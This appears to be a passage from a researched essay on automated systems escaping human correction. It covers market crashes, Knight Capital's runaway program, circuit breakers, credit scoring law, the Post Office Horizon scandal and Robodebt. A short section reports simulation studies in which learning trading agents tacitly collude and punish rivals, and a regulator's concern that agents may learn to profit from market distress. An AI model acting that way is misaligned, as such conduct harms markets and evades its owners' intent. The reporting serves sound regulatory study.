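The next day's trading was a rough test of this account. Futures were falling steeply again, and at 12:15 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading them, which kept most of the insurers from selling. The Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed soon after one o'clock, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This evidence is far from conclusive, because rumours of bankruptcies were circulating, and large companies' announcements that they would buy back their own shares did much to end the panic that afternoon.

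### Markets that crashed without the programs

The 1987 crash also hit countries without portfolio insurance, which is evidence against portfolio insurance as its cause. *The International Crash of October 1987* (Roll, 1988) found that 19 of the 23 national markets it compared fell by more than 20 per cent that month. Measured in local currency, the American fall was the fifth smallest. Asian markets outside Japan had their severe falls before New York opened on the 19th. Countries with computer-directed trading tended to have smaller falls, and by far the best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly its market had followed world prices before October.

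The comparison of monthly falls in 23 countries is strong evidence that a market can crash without trading programs, but weaker evidence that the programs did nothing in New York, because monthly figures can't show much about whether insurers made prices fall faster on one afternoon. The other countries were also an imperfect comparison group. American insurers had already sold futures worth about $3.6 billion between Wednesday and Friday, and the Brady Commission noted that foreign markets tended to follow New York, so the Asian falls on Monday morning may partly have been a response to American selling.

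A committee appointed by the Chicago exchange also disputed this account. Its *Final Report* (1988) argued that the crash did not start in Chicago, and that the apparent gap between futures and shares came largely from out-of-date share prices. The exchange had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Brady Commission had found the same distortion at Monday's opening. Neither finding offers any explanation for the insurers' sales other than their formulas. Bad news and high prices seem to account for the worldwide fall, and the formulas for some of its speed and depth in America, though how much is still uncertain.

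### Three days in August 2007

Twenty years later, some quantitative funds, which use computer models to pick shares, lost heavily while the share market as a whole was calm. Such a fund typically buys shares its model rates as too cheap and sells short an equal value of shares it rates as too expensive, meaning that it sells borrowed shares and buys them back later. If the whole market falls, the fund's gains on the shares it sold short roughly offset its losses on the shares it bought.

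Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT had no access to the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and sold short the ones that had done best. It would have earned an average of 1.38 per cent a day before costs in 1995, but only 0.13 per cent in 2007, presumably because so many people were using similar strategies. To earn its old profits, a fund had to borrow and trade on a larger scale.

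The simulated strategy lost 1.16 per cent on Tuesday 7 August 2007, 2.83 per cent on Wednesday and 2.86 per cent on Thursday. A fund with eight dollars of positions for every dollar of its own money would have lost about a quarter of its capital in those three days. On Friday the strategy gained 5.92 per cent, so a fund that had kept its positions would have recovered most of its loss, but many funds could not keep theirs. Goldman Sachs and other investors put $3 billion into one of Goldman's funds, which had lost roughly 30 per cent in a week.

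Khandani and Lo suggested that one large fund had closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had sold short pushed those prices up. Other funds with similar models held many of the same positions, so they lost money too. Some sold to cut their risk, which spread the losses further. Khandani and Lo called this a hypothesis and could not name the fund. The rapid recovery on Friday supports it, since prices moved by forced selling should return once the selling stops, unlike prices moved by bad news about the companies.

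Portfolio insurers had all bought the same kind of product. The funds of 2007 had built their models separately and in secret, but from similar research and data. A manager could understand every line of the fund's own program and still not know that dozens of rivals held the same shares.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell further in a few minutes than they do in most bad months, then recovered. On 30 September, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, published their staffs' explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

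Prices were already falling because of worries about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company was selling to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned, and its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

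The 9 per cent rule relied on high trading volume being a sign of plenty of buyers, which it usually is. The first buyers that afternoon included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less and try not to hold much at any moment. They soon sold the contracts on, often to one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m. they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to what they held. Suppose that 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute. The selling program's target for the next minute is then about 900. If the same contracts change hands five times, volume rises to 50,000 and the target to 4,500, although no new buyer has appeared. Volume was a proxy objective, and other programs' trading had made it an unreliable measure of how many buyers there were.

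The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000, when people took part and considered price and time as well as volume. By 2:45:28, buy orders waiting for the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of that morning's number. At that moment the Chicago exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

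Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many automatic traders had withdrawn because the prices looked wrong, and the only offers left for some shares were placeholders, which dealers had posted to meet a duty to quote a price and never expected anyone to accept. Some shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, sold for one cent. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their starting prices. Exchanges later cancelled those trades. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

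Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the role of high-frequency traders in *The Flash Crash* (2017). They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on each side. They used the first three days to identify accounts that traded a lot without building up large holdings, then studied the same accounts during the crash. Together, these firms never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. On all four days they tended to buy just before prices rose, probably because they reacted faster than traders who had not yet updated their offers. The statistical link between their trading and price changes was the same during the crash as before it.

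High-frequency programs seem to have traded on 6 May as they did every day, which left the market with very little capacity to handle a huge sale. The selling program also did what its owner had asked, so engineers who examined each program separately would have found nothing to repair.

### Sarao's orders

In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders meant to move prices and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. A spoofer might place large orders to sell slightly above the market price. Other traders' programs treat these orders as a sign of selling pressure and lower their own prices, and the spoofer buys at the lower price.

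According to the authorities, Sarao's false orders on 6 May made up a fifth or more of all the sell orders waiting in the E-mini market, and his program was running until a few minutes before the worst of the fall. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement, partly because he had helped the government catch others. His lawyers, Dechert (2020), referred to his "alleged role" in the crash, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said his trades "may have contributed" to it.

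That caution seems right. Sarao used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed, and he had stopped by the time prices fell fastest. He may have made a thin market thinner. His case also shows that programs that read one another's orders are vulnerable to people who place false ones.

### "Things that we can no longer read"

The best-known complaint about these trading programs came from Kevin Slavin, co-founder of several technology companies, in a 2011 TED talk. Slavin said that algorithms accounted for 70 per cent of the American stock market and that 9 per cent of the market had suddenly disappeared a year earlier. According to NPR's transcript, he said that "nobody to this day can even agree on what happened" and that people were "writing these things that we can no longer read".

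Taken literally, Slavin's claim about the crash was out of date when he made it. The official findings had come out more than nine months earlier and described the seller, the program's rule and the timing of events to the second. Mary Schapiro and Gary Gensler, who headed the two regulators, said in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) that the report identified what had happened. According to Trader's summary, Slavin also argued that no one ordered the crash and people only saw its results. It is true that no one ordered the crash itself, but it followed an order to sell 75,000 contracts regardless of price.

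The Chicago exchange objected that the mutual fund company's orders were a small part of the day's volume. Nanex, which sells market data, argued that the fund company had never sold at prices that pushed the market down, but the academics Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half its orders were set to accept whatever price was available. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Five years later, prosecutors presented a contributing cause that the official findings had not mentioned.

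Slavin told the radio programme that the interaction of many complex algorithms leaves no trail that explains it, only "a bunch of data". The regulators did find an explanation in the data, but his broader point still holds, because their staffs took nearly five months to account for 36 minutes of trading. During the crash, traders could see little besides prices, and some of them sensibly switched off their programs, which removed more buyers.

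### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The clearest case of a firm losing control of its own program happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' large "parent" orders into small "child" orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

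SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter used to stop Power Peg when the child orders added up to the parent order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of SMARS, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop without it. In July 2012, to prepare for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the yes-or-no flag that had switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of Knight's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

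When the market opened on 1 August, the flag on the eighth server switched on the old function, and the server kept sending out child orders for 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short $3.15 billion of others. Getting rid of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but they could not tell where it came from because the account collected unmatched trades from several sources. The program kept trading while they searched. They then removed the new code from the seven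 servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had the old function, and the flag now switched it on there too.

Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS at any time, but they could not see what was going wrong and kept looking for the cause instead. The SEC faulted the firm for giving its technicians no guidance about when to disconnect the system.

An automatic limit would have stopped the orders without anyone having to diagnose the fault. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have halted trading almost at once. Even a $1 billion limit would have halted it in about seven minutes.

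One firm's program caused most of the damage, rather than several programs reacting to one another, though Knight's orders did move the prices that others traded on. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight had had a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem, much as NORAD had fixed each false alarm, but did not check what else could send out wrong orders.

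### Halts, limits and kill switches

After the 1987 crash, the Brady Commission recommended circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices move too far. Congress did not act on the commission's proposals, as the economist Robert Litan notes, but the exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, a year before a new outcry against program trading. Regulators and exchanges added other overrides after 2010 and 2012. In the United States, these rules now work roughly as follows.

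| Override | How it works | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent; at 20 per cent it stops for the day | 1988; present thresholds 2013 |
| Limits on single shares | Most large companies' shares can trade only within 5 per cent of their recent average price, others within 10 per cent or more; if the price sticks at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes | Simple pauses 2010; price bands 2013 |
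| Pre-trade checks | A broker's computers have to reject orders that look wrong or duplicated, or that would take the firm past a preset amount of money | 2011 |
| Kill switch | A firm or an exchange cancels all of one trader's waiting orders and blocks new ones | Spread after 2012 |

The market-wide halt first operated on 27 October 1997, and it did so too easily because the exchanges had set the threshold in points. The Dow had risen so much that a loss of 350 points was only about 4.5 per cent. Trading stopped for half an hour, and after it resumed, prices fell fast enough to trigger a second halt, which closed the market early. The exchanges then switched to percentages. The halt did not operate during the flash crash because the Dow fell about 9 per cent, short of the 10 per cent threshold.

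Limits on price moves in single shares were a direct response to the one-cent trades. The first version stopped trading in a share if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The limits' hardest test came on 24 August 2015, when worries about China led many investors to sell at the opening and the Dow fell by almost 1,100 points within minutes. That morning exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds.

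An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and investors trade the fund itself like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Many shares opened late or were halted, so traders could not tell what the baskets were worth, and they withdrew. Some funds fell by 30 per cent or more while the shares they held fell far less. Encyclopedia.pub, a weak source but in line with the regulators' findings, says the post-2010 rules proved inadequate that day. The limits prevented trades at one cent, but they also interrupted the trading that keeps related prices consistent, as the breakdown of the New York order system had done in 1987. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a share after a halt.

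China had a worse experience with a market-wide breaker, which it introduced in January 2016. The rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Both limits took effect on 4 January, the first trading day, and on 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening. Investors who saw prices nearing a limit had sold quickly to avoid being stuck, which pushed prices closer to it. Because the two limits were so close together, the pause served mainly as a warning to sell. The regulator suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January.

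In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, market-wide halts stopped trading on the American stock market four times, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. On the 9th, prices fell 7 per cent within four minutes of the opening, which triggered the halt. The exchanges' systems stopped and restarted without serious trouble, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms later judged that the halts had worked as intended. Prices still ended 9.5 per cent down on the 12th and 12 per cent down on the 16th. These falls were not a failure of the halts, because investors had good reason to sell and a halt is only supposed to give them time to think. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

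Pre-trade checks have a mixed record. The rule requiring them was already in effect when Knight's program malfunctioned, and Knight became the first firm the SEC (2013) penalized under it, for $12 million. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's checks blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a program that began selling it in pieces. The trader had clicked past a long list of warnings, perhaps because he was used to warnings that meant nothing. By the time he cancelled the order, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares and prices across Europe had dropped. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024.

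A kill switch is harder to assess, because firms seldom announce that they have used one. European rules have required trading firms to have one since 2018. A switch would have helped Knight only if somebody had been willing to press it, and pressing it is expensive for a firm with a tenth of the market. Cutting off Knight's orders would also have stopped the trading that was working properly, and left the firm holding billions of dollars in shares that it could no longer sell. A switch that triggers automatically at a fixed loss avoids the hesitation, but if many firms' switches trigger within the same few minutes, buyers leave the market at once, as they did in the flash crash.

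### AI trading agents

Portfolio insurance and the 9 per cent rule were short formulas that a person could write down. By 2025, regulators were examining programs that learn to trade from experience, and agents, built on large language models, that can read news and place orders on their own.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms might rely on a few similar models and so take similar positions, which would lead them all to sell at once in a shock. The danger was the same in 1987 and 2007, except that firms then relied on similar formulas rather than a supplier's model. The committee also described a newer possibility, that a program that learns from its profits might learn that it earns more when markets are in distress and act in ways that make distress more likely, without anyone intending it.

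Two academic papers from the same year give some idea of how such programs behave, though only in simulated markets. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let programs learn to trade by trial and error. The programs did not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, so a regulator would find no agreement between their owners. Yet they came to trade less aggressively than they would have under real competition, and all of them earned more. In some settings they had learned to punish a rival that traded more aggressively. In others, aggressive trading had gone badly early on and they never tried it again.

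Alejandro Lopez-Lira tested language models as traders in a simulated share market. He gave them roles, such as a cautious investor who buys cheap shares or a trader who follows trends, and they kept to their instructions even when doing so lost money. That obedience may be what an owner wants, but it also means that many owners who give similar instructions to the same model could get the same trades at the same moment.

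British regulators have preferred to apply their existing rules, including the requirement for kill switches, to AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach and called for stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI. A bank can run most stress tests on itself, for example by estimating what it would lose if prices fell by a third. To test for a shock like the 1987 crash, the regulator would also have to know how other firms' programs would react once prices began to fall.

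## Bank, credit and government decisions that people could not contest

Knight Capital had a strong reason to stop a program that was costing it $10 million a minute. An institution has less reason to hurry when its program's mistakes mostly harm other people. If a bank's computer wrongly refuses a mortgage, the applicant may lose a house, while the bank only misses out on a little interest.

Applicants have lost the ability to correct what an institution believes about them, though they never had control of the computer itself. The institution may see no problem, since the system is working as the institution intended.

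Suppose a credit bureau has records on two men called David Hughes and puts one man's unpaid furniture bill on the other's file. A bank's program uses the file to calculate a score and refuses the second man a loan. The clerk can see the score but not what went into it, and sends him to the bureau. The bureau replies that it only passes on what shops report. The shop confirms, correctly, that a David Hughes owes it money. Everyone has answered honestly, but the bill is still on the wrong man's file. Weizenbaum complained that responsibility disappears when the military uses computers, and the same can happen with credit records.

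### The data centre that nobody built

In 1965 a committee of economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale asked the United States government to gather its statistical records in one national data centre. The planners counted about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes, spread across about 20 agencies. Researchers could not easily combine one agency's records of a family's income with another's records of its housing.

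Edgar Dunn, who reviewed the plan for the Bureau of the Budget, distinguished a statistical system from a system of dossiers. A statistical system would report how many families in Ohio earned under $3,000, but never what Mrs Jones earned. However, combining Mrs Jones's tax and census records requires knowing that both are hers, so a name or number has to stay attached at least until the records are linked. Anyone holding the linked tapes could then look her up, so Dunn's distinction depended on the staff agreeing not to do so.

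By 1966, students had made a slogan of the punched-card warning "do not fold, spindle or mutilate". In July that year, Cornelius Gallagher, a congressman from New Jersey, held three days of hearings on a proposed national data centre. He feared that a computer would come to measure each person's standing in society. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, told the hearings that stopping the centre would not remove the danger, because agencies and companies were already computerising their own files. Once telephone lines connected the computers, somebody could assemble the same dossier on a person from the separate files. A House committee recommended in 1968 that no work begin until the planners could guarantee privacy, and the government dropped the idea.

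The political scientist Alan Westin and his colleague Michael Baker then studied how organisations were using computers, largely by visiting 55 of them. In *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972), they reported that most had automated the files they already kept and had not begun collecting much more about people. This counts against the more alarming testimony of 1966. Paper files could also be wrong, secret and impossible to correct, and the finding fits Müller's observation that the worries about data processing in the 1960s were old ones, such as privacy and the power that comes with access to information.

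A government committee chaired by Willis Ware, also of RAND, proposed rules to address this worry in *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens* (1973). The rules would ban secret systems of records on people and require organisations to make sure their data were reliable enough for the intended purpose. People would be able to find out what a record about them contained and how an organisation used it, correct it, and prevent its use for a new purpose without their consent. Congress wrote much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, but only for federal agencies.

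### Credit files, scores and reasons

Credit bureaus already kept files on tens of millions of Americans. Investigators for one of the largest, the Retail Credit Company of Atlanta (now Equifax), asked neighbours about people's drinking and marriages. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that refuses somebody credit because of a bureau's report has to name the bureau. The person can then learn what the file contains and dispute entries, which the bureau has to check and delete if it can't verify them. The original act gave people no right to a copy of the file, and bureaus did not have to name the neighbours they had questioned.

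In a later study, published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their own credit reports. About one in five found an error that a bureau corrected after they disputed it. For about one in twenty participants, the correction raised their credit score enough that they might have got a cheaper loan.

Meanwhile, lenders were replacing the loan officer's judgment with a score. In 1956 William Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded a company that compared borrowers who had repaid with those who had not, and gave points for the traits that differed between the two groups. This resembles how Samuel's checkers program adjusted its weights, except that people made the updates, every few years. An invented scorecard for Mr Hughes, with a pass mark of 200, might look like this.

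| Factor | His points | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at present address | 40 | 35 | +5 |
| Time in present job | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Bank accounts | 40 | 35 | +5 |
| Record of payments | 30 | 90 | −60 |
| Total | 130 | 200 | −70 |

In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give people specific reasons for refusing them credit. Under the Federal Reserve's regulations, "you did not reach the qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason, but a lender may pick out the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed, as in the last column of the table. This law and the 1970 act would help Mr Hughes much more together than separately. He would learn from the lender that his record of payments was the main problem, and he could then ask the bureau for his file under the 1970 act and find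 the furniture bill. Without that bill his payments might have earned 100 points, and he would have passed with exactly 200.

In 1982 the business professor Noel Capon attacked credit scoring as "brute force" empiricism, because its designers would use any characteristic that predicted repayment without having to explain why it did. An applicant who is told he was rejected for changing jobs knows the true reason, but he still can't argue that he moved to a better job.

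### Whether the old way was better

Defenders of scoring point out that loan officers were no easier to argue with and may have been prejudiced. A scorecard at least gives two identical applicants the same score, while different officers might not treat them the same way.

There is good evidence that human lenders were prejudiced. Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the information lenders had when they judged mortgage applications in 1990. Black and Hispanic applicants were about eight percentage points more likely to be refused than white applicants with similar finances and properties. In 2002 three researchers from the mortgage company Freddie Mac compared human underwriters with its automated system on the same loans for lower-income buyers. The humans would have accepted about half of the loans and the system nearly nine-tenths, and the system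 was also better at predicting which borrowers would default. Freddie Mac was selling the system, but the comparison is fairly direct.

In 2007 the Federal Reserve told Congress that credit scores predicted repayment within every racial group and had probably made credit easier to get, but that average scores differed greatly between groups. Applying the same rule to everyone carries forward any past inequality in the data. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021) found that scores are also less accurate for groups that lenders have served poorly, mainly because those groups' credit files contain less information. Robert Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than white borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. Online lenders that relied on algorithms charged less unequal rates on some government-insured loans, but not on the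 main type of mortgage.

The defence is therefore partly right, since scoring probably did reduce one kind of unfairness in lending decisions. But the defence has little bearing on Mr Hughes's case, because his score, though consistent and unprejudiced, was based partly on another man's record.

### The French rule and its descendants

In March 1974 *Le Monde* revealed the SAFARI plan to link French government files through a single identity number, under a headline that described it as a hunt for the French. The government withdrew the plan and appointed a commission, whose work led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. American law gave people rights over the information, but the French law also limited how decisions could be made. It barred public bodies and private organisations from basing any decision that involved judging a person's behaviour solely on an automatically produced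 profile of that person. Courts could not base a judgment on such a profile at all. People also gained the right to know and challenge the reasoning behind computer results used against them.

The European Union adopted a similar rule in 1995 and again in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. People have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the organisation must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

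The word "solely" in Article 22 left a gap. A German woman whose bank refused her a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline, and called the rest a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision, but the bank didn't know how the score worked. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable account of how a firm used their data, and that handing over the formula would not be enough. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but in 2025 it loosened the rule to allow most solely automated decisions as long as similar safeguards are in place.

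Even the strict version covers only decisions made without real human involvement. In the worst British case, people made every decision but trusted the computer's output.

### A shortfall at the post office

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run most of Britain's post offices, often at the back of a shop. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a company owned by Fujitsu. It recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash and worked out how much money a branch should have. At the end of each accounting period the sub-postmaster counted the money.

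shortfall = cash Horizon expected − cash counted

A thief in the shop, a slip at the counter and a fault in the program all produce the same number.

Mr Justice Fraser described one such fault in a High Court judgment of December 2019. A sub-postmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording £8,000 in cash that she had moved to a smaller branch. The screen did not clear when she pressed Enter, so she kept pressing it, and Horizon recorded a new delivery each time. Horizon's records showed £32,000 where there was £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found 112 similar duplicates at 88 branches over about five years, and staff had corrected 108 of them.

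In her case the duplicates were easy to recognise. Most sub-postmasters could see only their own transactions and a total that seemed wrong, while Fujitsu held the detailed records. Some Fujitsu engineers could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office long denied. The contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated unexplained losses as falling under that rule. At the end of each accounting period, sub-postmasters could pay the shortfall themselves, accept it as a debt, or sign accounts stating that the money was there. Those who signed, hoping the error would correct itself, appeared to have committed false accounting. Prosecutors could then offer to drop a theft charge in return for a guilty plea to this lesser offence.

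Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, pleaded not guilty to stealing £74,000. In 2010, when she was pregnant, a jury convicted her and a judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Days before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers had received a Fujitsu note about a fault that was causing discrepancies in some branches' accounts, but her lawyers never saw it. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, sub-postmasters lacked the computing knowledge and forensic accounting skills to find such faults themselves.

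Even a very accurate system would have produced false shortfalls. If 14,000 branches balanced their accounts once a month and Horizon got one balance in 10,000 badly wrong, there would be about 17 false shortfalls a year and nearly 270 in 16 years. Head office could truthfully say that the system was right 99.99 per cent of the time, but that figure would not apply to the branches under investigation, because those are the ones where something has already gone wrong. Horizon was in fact less accurate than this, and the judge found that its first version was not remotely robust.

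### "The computer is always right"

A 1984 law required English prosecutors who relied on a computer's output to show that the machine had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the result. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended dropping the rule because it thought the rule was burdensome and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from bad data. From 2000 courts instead presumed that a computer had been working correctly. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the minister Sarah Sackman summarised the result as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

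A defendant can rebut the presumption that software was working by showing that it may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was not. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence that would raise the doubt, and a defendant had to know roughly what to ask for. A false shortfall also looked like theft, whereas the Law Commission had expected computer errors to be obvious.

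Governments have resisted changing the burden of proof because nearly all prosecutions now involve some computer evidence. In April 2024 ministers argued that a change could impede prosecutors and, in Baroness Kidron's summary, cause great delays. She later told the House of Lords that evidence so widespread should not "remain above the law", as Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records. A proposal from a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall would largely answer the objection about delays. The party relying on a system would first hand over its list of known faults and its audits, and would have to prove more only if these raised a doubt. In most cases this would mean copying a few documents, and the disclosure would have helped Misra.

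Restoring the 1984 rule might do less than its supporters hope. In 1993 the House of Lords allowed a store detective with no computing knowledge to vouch for a shop's tills. Patricia Owen was convicted in 1998, while the rule was still in force, of stealing £6,000 from her branch. She had used Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks.

The ministry proposed that any reform cover software such as Horizon but exclude evidence that a device merely records, including text messages and breathalyser readings. The breathalyser is an odd example, because it calculates its result. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In March 2026 the presumption was still law and ministers were offering changes to court procedure instead, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters,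 told the Lords that the subject had gone into the "too hard to deal with" category.

### How many, and what happened afterwards

Counts of the convictions differ. The figure of more than 700 usually refers to the Post Office's own prosecutions between 1999 and 2015, and other bodies brought further cases. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* gives the public inquiry's estimate that about 1,000 people were prosecuted, 50 to 60 were not convicted, and about 236 went to prison.

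In 2017 a group of sub-postmasters, which grew to 555, sued the Post Office. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The case settled in 2019 for £58 million, most of which went on legal costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In January 2024 a television drama brought the affair to millions of people. On 24 May an act of Parliament cancelled the remaining Horizon convictions in bulk (Mayer Brown, 2025). The act did not cover about 100 prosecutions by the benefits department, and the review of those was still unfinished in July 2026 (Flinders, 2026, *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*).

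Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, published the first volume of his report on 8 July 2025. He found that senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors, but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). He thought there was a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result, and estimated that about 10,000 were eligible for compensation.

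His finding makes it hard to describe Horizon as a system that people had lost control of. Only the sub-postmasters could not correct it. The Post Office could have investigated the faults and stopped prosecuting, but the inquiry's evidence suggests that it preferred not to look into them.

By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* lists four schemes, under which people with overturned convictions could accept a fixed £600,000 and most others £75,000, or ask for a full assessment. A year later, MPs were still urging ministers to clear the remaining shortfall claims by the end of 2026 and pressing Fujitsu to make an interim payment, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

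Nobody has yet stood trial over the prosecutions. In late November 2026, police were concentrating on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Police expected to have files ready for prosecutors in late 2027 or early 2028. Williams's final volume, which may assign blame, was due early in 2027.

The Capture cases have moved more slowly. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that ministers left them to the ordinary appeals process, partly because no Capture appeal had succeeded, whereas more than 100 Horizon appeals had succeeded before Parliament acted. Owen died in 2003. Her case reached the Court of Appeal in October 2025, and the Post Office opposed it. In June 2026 the government's advisers on compensation told the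 Post Office that its objections were not "right, just or fair".

### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's government made a similar mistake with Robodebt, a program that worked as designed. It looked for people who had earned more than they declared while on benefits. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. The program would count $1,000 of income in each fortnight for which she had truthfully declared nothing, and would send her a bill.

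Unlike a sub-postmaster, she could work out what had gone wrong, because the arithmetic was simple. But she had to prove the error with payslips that might be years old, and if she didn't, the debt stood. In both countries the institution treated its computer's figure as correct unless the other side could disprove it.

The government conceded in November 2019 that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against the method before the scheme began. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay the victims a further A$475 million.

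## Aircraft, robots and weapons that hand control back too late

Unlike sub-postmasters, who had no power to correct Horizon, airline pilots can switch off the autopilot at any moment and missile crews can call off a launch, so both formally control their machines. But in several accidents that investigators have reconstructed almost second by second, people with that power could not use it in time. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why in a five-page 1983 paper about control rooms and cockpits.

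### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. The designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble. Designers also leave the operator whatever they can't think how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

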